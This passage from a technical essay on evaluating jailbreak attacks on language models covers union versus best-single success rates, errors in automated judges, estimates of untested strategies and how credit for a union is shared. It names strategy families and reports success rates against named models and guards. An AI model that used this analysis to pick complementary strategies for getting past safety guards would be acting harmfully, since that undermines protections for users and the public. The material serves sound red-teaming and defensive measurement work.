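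Huang shows those rates in a bar chart, and a second experiment gives a better idea of their size. For each request, he drew 25 random sequences of transformations and counted a success if any of them worked. The rates ran from 83.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 91.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Huang describes them as comparable to the rates for the union of the 20 separate transformations. A single random sequence had a low rate. The experiment has no best single rate, because each request got its own random sequences.

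A simple model explains why middling strategies leave the most to gain. Suppose $m$ strategies each succeed on a share $p$ of requests and their outcomes are unrelated. The gap is then

$$U-b = 1-(1-p)^m-p.$$

For three strategies, this gap is 9 points when $p$ is 5%, peaks at 38 points when $p$ is about 42%, and falls to 5 points when $p$ is 95%. With more strategies, the gap peaks at a lower $p$. For ten strategies, the peak is about 70 points and occurs when each succeeds on 23% of requests.

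The gap is also zero when no strategy ever succeeds, but it can be large even when every strategy is weak. Under the same assumption, 28 strategies that each succeed on 3% of requests would together succeed on 57%. Real successes overlap more than this, so 57% is a rough upper estimate. Still, a low success rate for the best single strategy is weaker evidence of safety when the attacker has many strategies to try.

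### Configurations that mostly fail

Most of the 36 encoding configurations almost never worked. Their mean success rate was 16% on Mistral-7B, 7% on Qwen3-0.6B and 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, while the best configuration for each model reached 81%, 52% and 17%. Maple and colleagues express such differences with the measure described earlier, which they call the *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM). It is the difference between the best and mean rates, divided by the best rate.

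For automated rewriting, VSM was 0.43 on Mistral-7B and 0.31 on Qwen3-0.6B. For encoding, it was between 0.80 and 0.86 on all three models. The best encoding result on Mistral-7B was about five times the average.

VSM depends heavily on which settings a tester includes. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Removing them would lower VSM from 0.84 to about 0.52, while the best rate would stay at 17% and the union at 43%. Adding more settings that don't work would raise VSM. The measure is useful for judging whether a published rate is typical of a stated list of settings, but VSM values from different lists aren't comparable.

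The encoding results also need a closer look before they can count as evidence about a choice of strategies. One of the two settings that Maple and colleagues varied is the number of letters the code leaves unchanged, from 0 to 26. On all three models, the best configuration left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was in plain English.

On Mistral-7B, at least one of the six configurations that leave all letters unchanged succeeded on 95% of requests, and the other thirty added only 5 points. On Qwen3-0.6B, the six reached 83% and the others added 2 points. These six configurations differ only in how many worked examples come before the request, so most of the gap on these two models comes from varying that number. The models might have answered some of these unencoded requests without any attack.

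Encoding made more of a difference on Llama-3.1-8B. The configurations that left all letters unchanged succeeded on 31 of the 100 requests, and those that changed eight letters succeeded on 16. Together they succeeded on 43, so only four requests were in both groups.

The rewriting and encoding tests used only 100 requests, so any single rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. They also covered only models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Maple and colleagues left out commercial models because running every configuration on them would have cost too much.

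### What a defence does to the gap

Developers can stop one kind of strategy and leave the union rate almost unchanged. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role play. Wei and colleagues report that every role-play attack failed on it, including popular ones that worked on GPT-4. Their table does show a 9% rate, or about three of the 32 requests, for one of the four role-play prompts they took from a sharing site, so the resistance may not have been quite complete. In all, 12 of the 28 strategies failed on every request, but at least one of the other 16 succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

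The mean rate, best single rate and union rate can also disagree about whether a defence helped. Zhang and colleagues added a step before the guard that transcribes any image and restates a disguised request in plain language, so that the guard can recognise it. This changed the three rates very differently for two of the guards:

| Guard | Mean rate | Best single rate | Union rate |
|---|---|---|---|
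| WildGuard alone | 19% | 45% | 77% |
| WildGuard with restatement | 11% | 46% | 68% |
| LlamaGuard-3 alone | 17% | 36% | 66% |
| LlamaGuard-3 with restatement | 17% | 49% | 78% |

With WildGuard, the extra step protected nine more of the 100 requests, but the best single rate does not show this improvement. With LlamaGuard-3, the mean does not show a clear loss of protection against requests hidden in program code. Without the extra step, these requests succeeded only 2% of the time. The restatement described the code but dropped the harmful content, so the guard let the prompt through, and the success rate rose to 49%. The mean stayed level because several other attacks became less successful.

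Zhang and colleagues found a milder disagreement between the rates for a published defence that paraphrases each prompt several times and takes a majority vote over the answers. Doubling the number of paraphrases from five to ten lowered the mean rate from 23.5% to 22.0% and the best single rate from 51% to 48%, but the union rate rose from 81% to 83%. The change protected four requests and exposed six others, a difference well within chance, so the extra paraphrases appear to have given no measurable protection against an attacker who can switch strategies.

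Lowering the union rate came with many more refusals of harmless requests. When WildGuard also screened the text before restatement, its union rate fell to 43%, but the system refused 83% of a set of harmless requests that look risky, compared with 26% for the model without a guard. None of the 30 combinations of guard, model and method in the main experiment brought the union rate to 40% or below while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless requests.

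### The strongest current models

No one appears to have published a union rate for any flagship model of 2026, and researchers seldom ask for one. Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 judged attacks by success rate alone. They point out that two attacks with similar success rates might exploit quite different weaknesses, but none of the seven attack measures in their framework compares two attacks on the same requests.

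FAR.AI's leaderboard has come closest to producing the necessary data. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisation built 1,500 attack variants from 67 published or in-house techniques. In the first stage of testing, FAR.AI ran every variant on 40 requests against each of four models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. This produced 60,000 outcomes per model, from which FAR.AI could calculate a union rate.

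The leaderboard instead counts "universal" jailbreaks, variants that succeed on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of the 500 variants that an experienced red-teamer put together, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In any area with a universal jailbreak, the best single jailbreak succeeds on at least 75% of requests, so a choice of jailbreaks can add at most 25 points.

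The count was zero for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but this puts almost no limit on the union rate. A variant had to succeed on at least four of the eight requests in an area to pass the first stage. Variants that each succeeded on a different set of three requests would all have been dropped, even if together they covered all eight. Both models' strong defences make this unlikely, but only the outcome tables could rule it out.

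A union calculated from those tables would also be very sensitive to the judge's false successes, which accumulate as attacks are added (*Depth, Not Breadth*, 2026). When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against people, it marked 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks as successes. At that rate, a request that failed in all 1,500 variants would still be marked as a success about 35 times, and the union rate would be close to 100% even if no attack had worked. Someone would have to read the answers that the judge marked as successes before calculating the union.

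## Three ways a measured union can mislead

Testers who add strategies also add tries, so some of the gain they credit to variety may come from repetition. Each extra answer also gives the judge another chance to mark a failure as a success, which raises the union rate. Strategies missing from the test make the rate too low.

### More strategies mean more tries

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that the tester has to define first. That definition covers what counts as a success, which requests the test set represents, what the attacker may do, and how several attempts at a request combine into one verdict. Two ASRs are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable probabilities. Otherwise, comparing them is like comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one.

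The union rate and the best single rate are two such probabilities, and papers sometimes give them the same name. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" ASR for the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, while another uses it for the success rate of the best attack.

The main example is a published comparison of 392 answers from a newer method with one answer from an older method. The newer method drew eight answers under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses words, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method refined a prompt over 500 steps, but the judge saw only the answer to the final version. Scoring the answers to 392 of those 500 versions would have matched the newer method more closely.

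Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by itself by sending 100 plain requests to Llama 2 13B and drawing 49 answers per request under each setting. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under almost every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success and fewer had practically none.

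A small chance of success per try on many requests can produce a high success rate after 49 tries. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% after both one try and 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, the rate is again 20% after one try but practically 100% after 49.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B on 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks. In that comparison, plain requests succeeded 31% of the time with one answer each. The best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each plain request, at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%.

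The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point difference means little. The 83% may also be too high. Nguyen and colleagues appear to have used the classifier behind it as one of three judges when they repeated plain requests 100 times on the same model. That classifier counted 80% of the requests as broken and a check for refusal phrases counted all of them, while the stricter judge counted half and the informal reading about 42%. Even 42% is a lot for an attacker who only repeats the request.

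### Comparing equal numbers of tries

The remedy is to compare $k$ different strategies, tried once each, with $k$ tries of the best one. Let $p_{is}$ be the chance that one try of strategy $s$ succeeds on request $i$, and suppose that tries are independent. The expected success rates are

$$U_k=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[1-\prod_{s=1}^{k}(1-p_{is})\Big],\qquad R_k(s)=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[1-(1-p_{is})^k\Big],$$

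where $U_k$ is the union over the $k$ strategies and $R_k(s)$ is the result of trying strategy $s$ alone $k$ times. With $b$ for the best single strategy, the usual gap splits into two parts:

$$U_k-R_1(b)=\underbrace{\big[R_k(b)-R_1(b)\big]}_{\text{repetition}}+\underbrace{\big[U_k-R_k(b)\big]}_{\text{variety}}.$$

The variety part can be negative. Suppose one strategy succeeds 50% of the time on each request and another succeeds 40% of the time. Trying each once succeeds on 70% of requests, 20 points more than one try of the better strategy. But two tries of the better strategy succeed on 75%, so the attacker would do better to repeat that strategy than to try the other.

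Now suppose the first strategy always succeeds on half of the requests and never on the others, while the second always succeeds on a different 40% and never on the rest. The single rates are again 50% and 40%, and the union is 90%. Repeating the better strategy gains nothing, so the whole 40-point gap between its rate and the union comes from variety.

A reader without data on repeated tries can still put limits on what repetition would have achieved:

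$$R_1(b)\ \le\ R_k(b)\ \le\ 1-\big(1-R_1(b)\big)^k.$$

The lower limit applies when each request either always or never succeeds, and the upper limit when all requests have the same chance of success. If a union exceeds the upper limit, repeating the best strategy can't explain it. Few unions will, since strategies that succeed independently and at equal rates only just reach it. A union can exceed it only if the strategies' successes have negative covariance, meaning that one strategy tends to succeed where another fails.

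The best strategy for one try may not be the best for $k$ tries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks, each limited to the same number of answers from the target model. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a strategy that uses a second model to search for better wordings succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five tries, while one that makes random small changes to the text succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 96.0% and the search on 91.5%. A fair comparison therefore needs the strategy with the highest $R_k$, which the tester may not know until every strategy has had $k$ tries.

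He and colleagues count tries because every attacker needs them, testers can count them directly, and providers limit them or suspend accounts that make too many harmful ones. But attacks that use the same number of tries can take different amounts of work. The most successful attack in their comparison had an average success rate of 98.7% over five models and needed only 3.9 tries per request, but it first made many calls to a second model to prepare its prompts. He and colleagues report those calls separately.

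Nguyen and colleagues recommend another baseline, in which the tester sends the unaltered request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Comparing the attack with this baseline separates the effect of the strategies from the effect of repeating the request.

### Do the published gaps pass?

The rewriting results of Maple and colleagues fail the comparison at three tries. Each round of rewriting submits one prompt to the target, so three sets of instructions with one round each use as many tries as one set with three rounds. The single set did better on both models:

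| Model | Tries per request | Three sets of instructions | Best set alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 48% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 66% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 88% | not measured; between 69% and 97% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 93% | not measured; between 75% and 98% |

The later rounds build on the model's earlier answers, so they are more than repetition, but an attacker could still use them with the same three tries. At nine tries, the fair comparison is three separate runs of the best set, with three rounds each. The limits derived above are too wide to show whether these runs would have done better or worse than the union.

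The encoding gaps are also unresolved. A fair comparison would need another 35 answers per request from the best of the 36 configurations. On Mistral-7B, repetition probably explains most of the gap, since the configurations that left the request in plain English accounted for nearly all of the union.

In the other tests, Wei and colleagues, Huang, and Zhang and colleagues had their models answer without randomness, so $R_k(b)$ would have stayed close to $R_1(b)$. Almost all of the gap in those tests therefore comes from differences between the strategies.

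He et al. report another such case. One hand-written template succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and eight related templates, each tried once without randomness, together succeeded on 95.5%. Random changes to the text took 100 tries to reach about the same rate.

Such tests can't show how well repetition would have worked on a model whose answers vary randomly, as a public chatbot's usually do. The gap that Zhang and colleagues measured is good evidence that their eleven disguises work on different requests, but not that an attacker with eleven tries should use each disguise once.

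### Judge errors add up

Let $f$ be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of unsuccessful answers that it marks as successes. If a request draws $m$ answers and all of them are failures, the judge gets each one right with probability $1-f$. If its errors are independent, it gets all $m$ right with probability $(1-f)^m$. The chance that it wrongly marks the request as broken is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

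If the judge's false-positive rate $f$ is 2% and its errors are independent across strategies, the chance of at least one false positive is 2% with one strategy, 33% with 20 and 76% with 70. To keep that chance below 5%, $f$ would have to be about 0.26% with 20 strategies and 0.07% with 70.

The judge's false positives inflate the union but hardly affect the best single strategy's success rate, so they widen the gap between the two. Suppose the best of 20 strategies truly succeeds on 20% of requests and the union is truly 30%. With a judge that recognises every real success but has a 2% false-positive rate, the measured rates would be about 22% and 53%, and the gap would appear to be about 32 points instead of 10.

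Independent errors are close to the worst case. A judge that is always wrong about the answers to 2% of requests and always right about the rest also has an average error rate of 2%, but it wrongly marks only 2% of requests however many strategies the tester adds. Real judges probably fall between these cases, because some requests are harder to judge than others.

### How often judges are wrong

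Recent measurements suggest that a 2% false-positive rate would be good for an automated judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The most accurate was JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its false-positive rate was 5.8% on a set of 400 answers and 3.9% on a set of 330 that contained no refusals. With 20 strategies and independent errors, a judge with these error rates would falsely mark 70% and 55% of unbroken requests as broken, respectively.

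JADES and the first set come from the same researchers, so JADES's lead on that set may partly reflect a shared idea of success. Neither rate carries over directly to a new test, because each depends on the mix of answers. A well-defended model gives mostly plain refusals, which should be easier to judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse figures, including accuracies of 45% and 58% for the HarmBench judge. But people labeled only the answers that one automated judge had already marked as harmful after it was run on all the attack results. The accuracies apply to answers from that group, so they show how judges do on hard cases and can't serve as $f$ in the formula.

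By the paper's counts, people agreed that the answer was harmful in only 1,437 of 6,642 cases, or about 22%. (The paper reverses the percentages, but it also reports that ratings were rarer at higher levels of harm, which fits the counts.) The errors also changed the ranking of attacks. On one small Gemma model, a strategy that samples a large number of answers per request had the highest success rate before correction for false successes and the lowest after it.

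An outcome table can itself give some idea of $f$. A strategy's measured success rate includes the judge's false successes, so if the measured rate is near zero, the judge seldom counts that strategy's failures as successes. In the encoding test on Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations had no successes in 2,400 answers, so the judge made no false-positive errors on those answers. It may have made more on the other twelve configurations, whose answers probably looked less like refusals or nonsense, but the results rule out a uniform error rate of 2%.

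The gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured between the best single disguise and the union would also remain if the judge had a plausible error rate. With the guard WildGuard in place, the best of eleven disguises succeeded on 45% of requests and the union was 77%. If the judge's false-positive rate was 2%, the true figures would be about 44% and 71%, and the gap would shrink from 32 points to 27. If the rate was 5.8%, the gap would shrink to about 14 points. The lower rate seems more likely, because the least successful disguise scored only 1% in the test without a guard.

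### Missed successes

Judges also miss real successes. If a judge recognises each one with probability $t$, and $r$ of the $m$ answers to a request are real successes, the chance that it marks the request as broken is

$$1-(1-t)^r(1-f)^{m-r}.$$

Missed successes have little effect on the union for requests that many strategies break. With $t$ at 35% and no false positives, the judge would count as broken 88% of the requests that five strategies break, but only 35% of those that a single strategy breaks. Requests that only one strategy breaks often lift the union above the best single rate, so a judge with a low $t$ can hide much of the gap.

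*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found that small judges can be this bad or worse. Each test applied nine kinds of jailbreak to 100 requests, and eight judges sorted the 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. On answers from Gemma-3-12B, a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of them as compliance, while the reference judge labelled 128 as compliance. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the answers, because most of them were plain refusals.

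The small judges usually labelled the successes they missed as evasion, especially when the harmful content came as a story or a historical account. In the answers of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the reference judge found 26 successes for fictional framing, and two of the small judges detected none of them. With either of those two judges, the fictional framing column of the outcome table would show no successes, and the union would omit every request that only fictional framing could break.

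The reference judge is also a language model, and it may miss successes too. People who labelled samples of the same answers found compliance in about 27% and 28% of them, after weighting, while the reference judge found it in 17% and 15%.

### Checking the successes

A tester can reduce false successes by having a second judge confirm each one. If each judge has a false-positive rate of 2% and their errors are unrelated, both will mistake a failed attempt for a success only 0.04% of the time. The chance of wrongly marking an unbroken request as broken then falls to 0.8% with 20 strategies and 2.8% with 70.

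However, judges tend to share errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that several judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. A judge's accuracy was as low as 17% on answers that all the other judges had misjudged. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's errors, the chance of a false mark is still 18% with 20 strategies and 50% with 70.

*The Great Pretender* proposes asking the same judge several times and counting a success only if every verdict agrees. This removes errors caused by randomness in the judge, but not errors the judge makes every time.

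*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting the request as broken. With 20 strategies and a false-positive rate of 2%, requiring two flagged answers lowers the chance of wrongly counting a request as broken from 33% to 6%. But if the two answers must come from different strategies, the rule also discards requests that only one strategy breaks. In the running example with strategies A to D, the union would fall from nine requests to six. If the model's answers vary between runs, it is better to rerun the strategy that produced the flagged answer.

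The most dependable remedy is to have a person read the flagged answers, which needn't take long. With 100 unbroken requests, 20 strategies and a 2% false-positive rate, the judge would flag about 40 answers by mistake. On requests that really are broken, the reader can stop at the first real success. To catch missed successes, someone should also read a sample of the answers the judge marked as failures, including some from every strategy. As an easy first check, Bin Safi suggests printing how often the judge used each label. If it labeled 180 answers as evasion and none as compliance, it probably needs replacing.

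### Strategies missing from the test

Even with a perfect judge, the union covers only the strategies in the test. One way to estimate how many more requests other strategies could succeed on is to see how quickly the tested ones stopped adding new requests to the union.

The order in which a tester adds strategies affects the shape of the union's curve. In the running example, if the tester starts with the best strategy and always adds the one that gains the most, the union contains 5, 8, 9 and 9 requests. The curve ends flat because the tester left the least useful strategy until last. Maple and colleagues plot their unions this way. Such a plot shows how few configurations an attacker needs, but it is little help in estimating what an untested one would add.

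The average over all possible orders avoids this problem. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an exact formula for repeated tries that works equally well for strategies. Let $c_i$ be the number of strategies that succeed on request $i$, out of $m$. If someone picks $j$ of the $m$ strategies at random, the expected number of requests they break is

$$C(j)=\sum_i\left[1-\binom{m-c_i}{j}\Big/\binom{m}{j}\right].$$

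The fraction is the chance that all $j$ strategies come from the $m-c_i$ that fail on request $i$. In the running example, two strategies succeed on each of six requests (1 to 5 and 8), one strategy succeeds on each of three (6, 7 and 9), and none succeeds on request 10:

| Strategies picked | From the six requests | From the three requests | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
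| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.25 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The fourth strategy adds 0.75 requests on average. Removing a strategy loses only the requests that no other strategy breaks, which is two for C, one for D and none for A or B. That makes three requests across four strategies, an average of 0.75.

If a fifth strategy comes from the same pool as the first four, it should add about as much as the fourth did, or slightly less. So, with $Q_1$ for the number of requests that exactly one strategy breaks,

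$$\text{expected new requests from one more strategy}\approx\frac{Q_1}{m}.$$

This is a version of the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. Ecologists use it to judge how many species they have missed after several visits to a site. Here, each strategy corresponds to a visit and each broken request to a species.

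### Estimating what remains

The Chao estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many species, or here requests, remain in total. Suppose a strategy drawn at random from the pool succeeds on request $i$ with probability $p_i$. The expected numbers of requests that zero, one and two of the $m$ strategies break are

$$Q_0=\sum_i(1-p_i)^m,\quad Q_1=m\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1},\quad Q_2=\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{m-2}.$$

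The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the middle sum can't exceed the product of the other two. Rearranging gives

$$Q_0\ \ge\ \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}.$$

The sums can leave out requests that no strategy in the pool could break, so the right-hand side is a lower limit on the breakable requests that the test missed. The tester replaces the expected numbers with the observed ones. In the running example, $Q_1=3$ and $Q_2=6$ give a lower limit of about 0.56 missed requests, for a total of roughly 9.6 breakable requests out of ten. The 0.56 is less than the Good–Turing estimate of 0.75 for a single further strategy. Four strategies and ten requests are far too few for either figure to be precise.

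The published rewriting results allow a rough calculation. After one round on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 24, 19 and 17 of the 100 requests, for 60 successes in total and a union of 48. These totals mean that between 36 and 42 requests were each broken by only one set. A fourth set of the same kind should then add about 12 to 14 requests to the union. The Chao estimate gives at least 36 further breakable requests, for a total of 84 or more. With three rounds each, the original three sets reached a union of 88. This confirms that many of the remaining requests were breakable, but it doesn't test the estimate directly because it added rounds rather than new instructions.

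False successes also inflate these estimates, because they tend to appear alone in a row of the outcome table and so add to $Q_1$. With 20 strategies and a 2% false-positive rate, the judge would wrongly record exactly one success for about 27 of every 100 requests that no strategy had broken. A tester who hasn't confirmed the successes will therefore expect too much from the next strategy of the same kind.

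### When new strategies are different

Both estimates assume that the next strategy is drawn at random from the same pool as the earlier ones. But people who design jailbreaks look at the requests on which the known strategies fail and try to build something that works on them.

The running example shows how far off the estimate can be. A tester who had run only A and B would have broken five requests, four with both strategies and request 5 with just one. The Good–Turing estimate of what a third strategy would add is half a request. Strategy C would add three, because it works on requests where A and B both fail. Adding near-copies of A to the test would lower the estimate further without making the model any safer.

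The estimate also can't exceed the mean success rate of the strategies tested, because $Q_1$ can't exceed the total number of successes. This is a serious limitation for a model that resists most strategies but not all of them.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, for example, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 strategies against ten models, with the same requests and judge throughout. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the mean success rate was 9.1% and half of the strategies never succeeded, but one strategy that disguises the request succeeded 82% of the time.

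Without that strategy, the other 29 have a mean success rate of about 6.6%, so the Good–Turing estimate of what the next one would add is at most 6.6 points. The missing strategy would add that little only if the other 29 together had already broken at least 75% of the requests. Success rates alone don't rule that out, but strategies that mostly failed would have to overlap very little to reach 75%.

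New strategies also reach test sets late. Fang and colleagues write that engineers usually have to rebuild each published attack by hand, so it enters a shared test suite weeks or months after publication, though they don't measure the delay. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they call the result a "growing coverage gap" and cite a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024. The strategy that did so well against GPT-OSS-120B dates from February 2025, so a test set last updated at the end of 2024 would not have included it.

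A test can include a strategy by name and still understate the union because it uses a weak copy. Jailbreak Foundry uses AI agents to turn a paper into a working attack, in 28 minutes on average. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were within 0.3 points of the published rates on average, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. For five attacks, the average success rate was 86.3% when the agents could consult the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper.

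Automation can shorten the delay for published strategies, but attacks that someone adapts to a particular defence generally beat any fixed test set.

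## Measuring how strategies complement one another

A new strategy makes a test more thorough only if it succeeds on requests where the existing strategies fail. Testers therefore need a way to measure *complementarity*, the degree to which strategies succeed on different requests. A strategy's own success rate doesn't measure this, and the union rate doesn't show which strategies account for the total.

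### Two strategies at a time

Let $f_s$ be the share of requests on which strategy $s$ fails. If strategies $s$ and $t$ failed independently, both would fail on a share $f_s f_t$. The *failure covariance* is the difference between the actual share and this product:

$$\text{share on which both fail}=f_s f_t+\mathrm{Cov}(s,t).$$

The union rate of the two strategies is 1 minus the left-hand side, so the pair does worse than independent strategies would when the covariance is positive and better when it is negative.

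In the running example, A succeeds on requests 1 to 5, B on 1 to 4, C on 6 to 8, and D on 5, 8 and 9. The six pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, actual | Covariance | Union rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 50% | +0.20 | 50% |
| A and C | 35% | 20% | −0.15 | 80% |
| A and D | 35% | 30% | −0.05 | 70% |
| B and C | 42% | 30% | −0.12 | 70% |
| B and D | 42% | 30% | −0.12 | 70% |
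| C and D | 49% | 50% | +0.01 | 50% |

A and C have the most negative covariance and the highest union rate of any pair.

Covariance is hard to interpret when both strategies are weak. If two strategies each succeed on 3% of requests and never on the same one, they complement each other as well as they can, yet their covariance is only −0.0009. If they succeeded on the same requests, it would be +0.029. For a model that resists most attacks, it is clearer to report the number of requests on which both strategies succeed next to the number expected by chance. In the encoding test on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the configurations that left the request in plain English and those that changed eight letters succeeded on four of the same requests, while about five would be expected by chance.

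### Why separate attempts fail together

The theory behind this measure comes from software engineering. Some engineers hoped to make critical programs, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer would run every version and take a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, a majority would very rarely be wrong at the same time.

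Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was too optimistic. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers in some population whose program would fail on input $x$. For a given input, two programs drawn at random from that population both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

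The first term on the right is the value we would expect if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Because some inputs are harder than others, even programs written separately will tend to fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

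The effect can be much larger than that. For one plausible but invented spread of difficulty, they calculated that an engineer would need 17 versions to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested the independence assumption experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and concluded that reliability estimates must allow for dependent errors.

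For jailbreaks, requests take the place of inputs and strategies the place of programs. An attacker needs only one success, so the majority vote drops out and what matters is the chance that every attempt fails. If $\theta_i$ is the chance that a strategy drawn at random from a pool fails on request $i$, the expected union rate of $k$ draws is

$$U_k=1-\frac1n\sum_i\theta_i^{\,k}\ \le\ 1-\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\theta_i\Big)^{k}.$$

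The inequality holds because raising to the power $k$ is a convex operation, so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average.

Suppose that half of the requests have no chance of success and each of the others has a 60% chance on every try. The mean success rate is 30%. If every try had an independent 30% chance, at least one of three tries would succeed on $1-0.7^3$, or 65.7%, of requests. The actual figure is half of $1-0.4^3$, or 46.8%. With ten tries, the independence assumption predicts 97%, but the actual figure cannot exceed 50%.

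A positive covariance is therefore weak evidence that two strategies exploit the same flaw. It may only mean that the model refuses some requests more firmly than others, whatever the strategy.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every program comes from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. With $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the failure chances under two methods, the chance that one program of each kind fails is

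$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_1\theta_2]=\mathbb{E}[\theta_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_2]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The example above shows this if we add a second kind of strategy with the opposite pattern. It has a 60% chance of success on the requests where the first kind never works, and no chance on the rest. Both kinds have a mean success rate of 30%. Two tries of the same kind succeed on 42% of requests, two independent tries with a 30% chance on every request would succeed on 51%, and one try of each kind succeeds on 60%.

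Mixing methods helps on average even when the covariance is positive, because

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_1^2]+\mathbb{E}[\theta_2^2]\big)-\mathbb{E}[\theta_1\theta_2]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2\big]\ \ge 0.$$

If an attacker tries each of two strategies once, the chance that both attempts fail is no higher than the average, over the two strategies, of the chance that two attempts with the same strategy both fail. Because this comparison is with the average, two attempts with the stronger strategy may still work best if it is much stronger than the other.

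With real jailbreaks, differences in difficulty can still outweigh differences in method. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven unusually varied disguises, but the union was smaller than expected under independence. The invented strategies A to D have a larger union than expected, 90% rather than 85%.

### Sharing the credit for a union

Individual success rates and pairwise covariances don't determine what share of requests three or more strategies together succeed on. For example, with four requests, one strategy might succeed on requests 1 and 2, and another on 1 and 3. A third could succeed on 2 and 3, or on 1 and 4. Either way, each strategy has a 50% success rate and every pair has a covariance of zero. But together the three strategies succeed on 75% of the requests in the first case and 100% in the second.

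One measure that uses the whole set is a strategy's *marginal contribution*, the number of requests that leave the union when the tester removes that strategy. In the running example, the four marginal contributions add up to three requests, although the union contains nine. Two strategies succeed on each of the other six requests, so those requests don't count toward any strategy's marginal contribution.

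The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group fairly among its members, avoids this problem. Imagine that the strategies join the test one at a time, and credit each with the requests it adds to the union when it joins. A strategy's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. With $R(S)$ for the number of requests that at least one strategy in the set $S$ breaks, and $P_\pi(s)$ for the strategies that come before $s$ in the order $\pi$,

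$$\phi_s=\frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[R\big(P_\pi(s)\cup\{s\}\big)-R\big(P_\pi(s)\big)\Big].$$

With 20 strategies there are more than two quintillion orders, but the union rate allows a shortcut. Consider a single request $i$ that $c_i$ strategies break. In any order, the first of those strategies to join adds the request to the union. The later ones add nothing, because the request is already there, and strategies that fail on the request never add it. Each of the $c_i$ strategies comes first among them in the same share of orders, $1/c_i$, so each earns an average credit of $1/c_i$ for this request. Adding up the requests gives

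$$\phi_s=\sum_{i:\,c_i>0}\frac{y_{is}}{c_i},$$

where $y_{is}$ is again the outcome table's entry, 1 or 0, for request $i$ and strategy $s$. In other words, the strategies that break a request share one point equally. A spreadsheet can do this in a single pass over the outcome table.

Strategy C, for instance, earns a full point each for requests 6 and 7 and half a point for request 8, which D also breaks:

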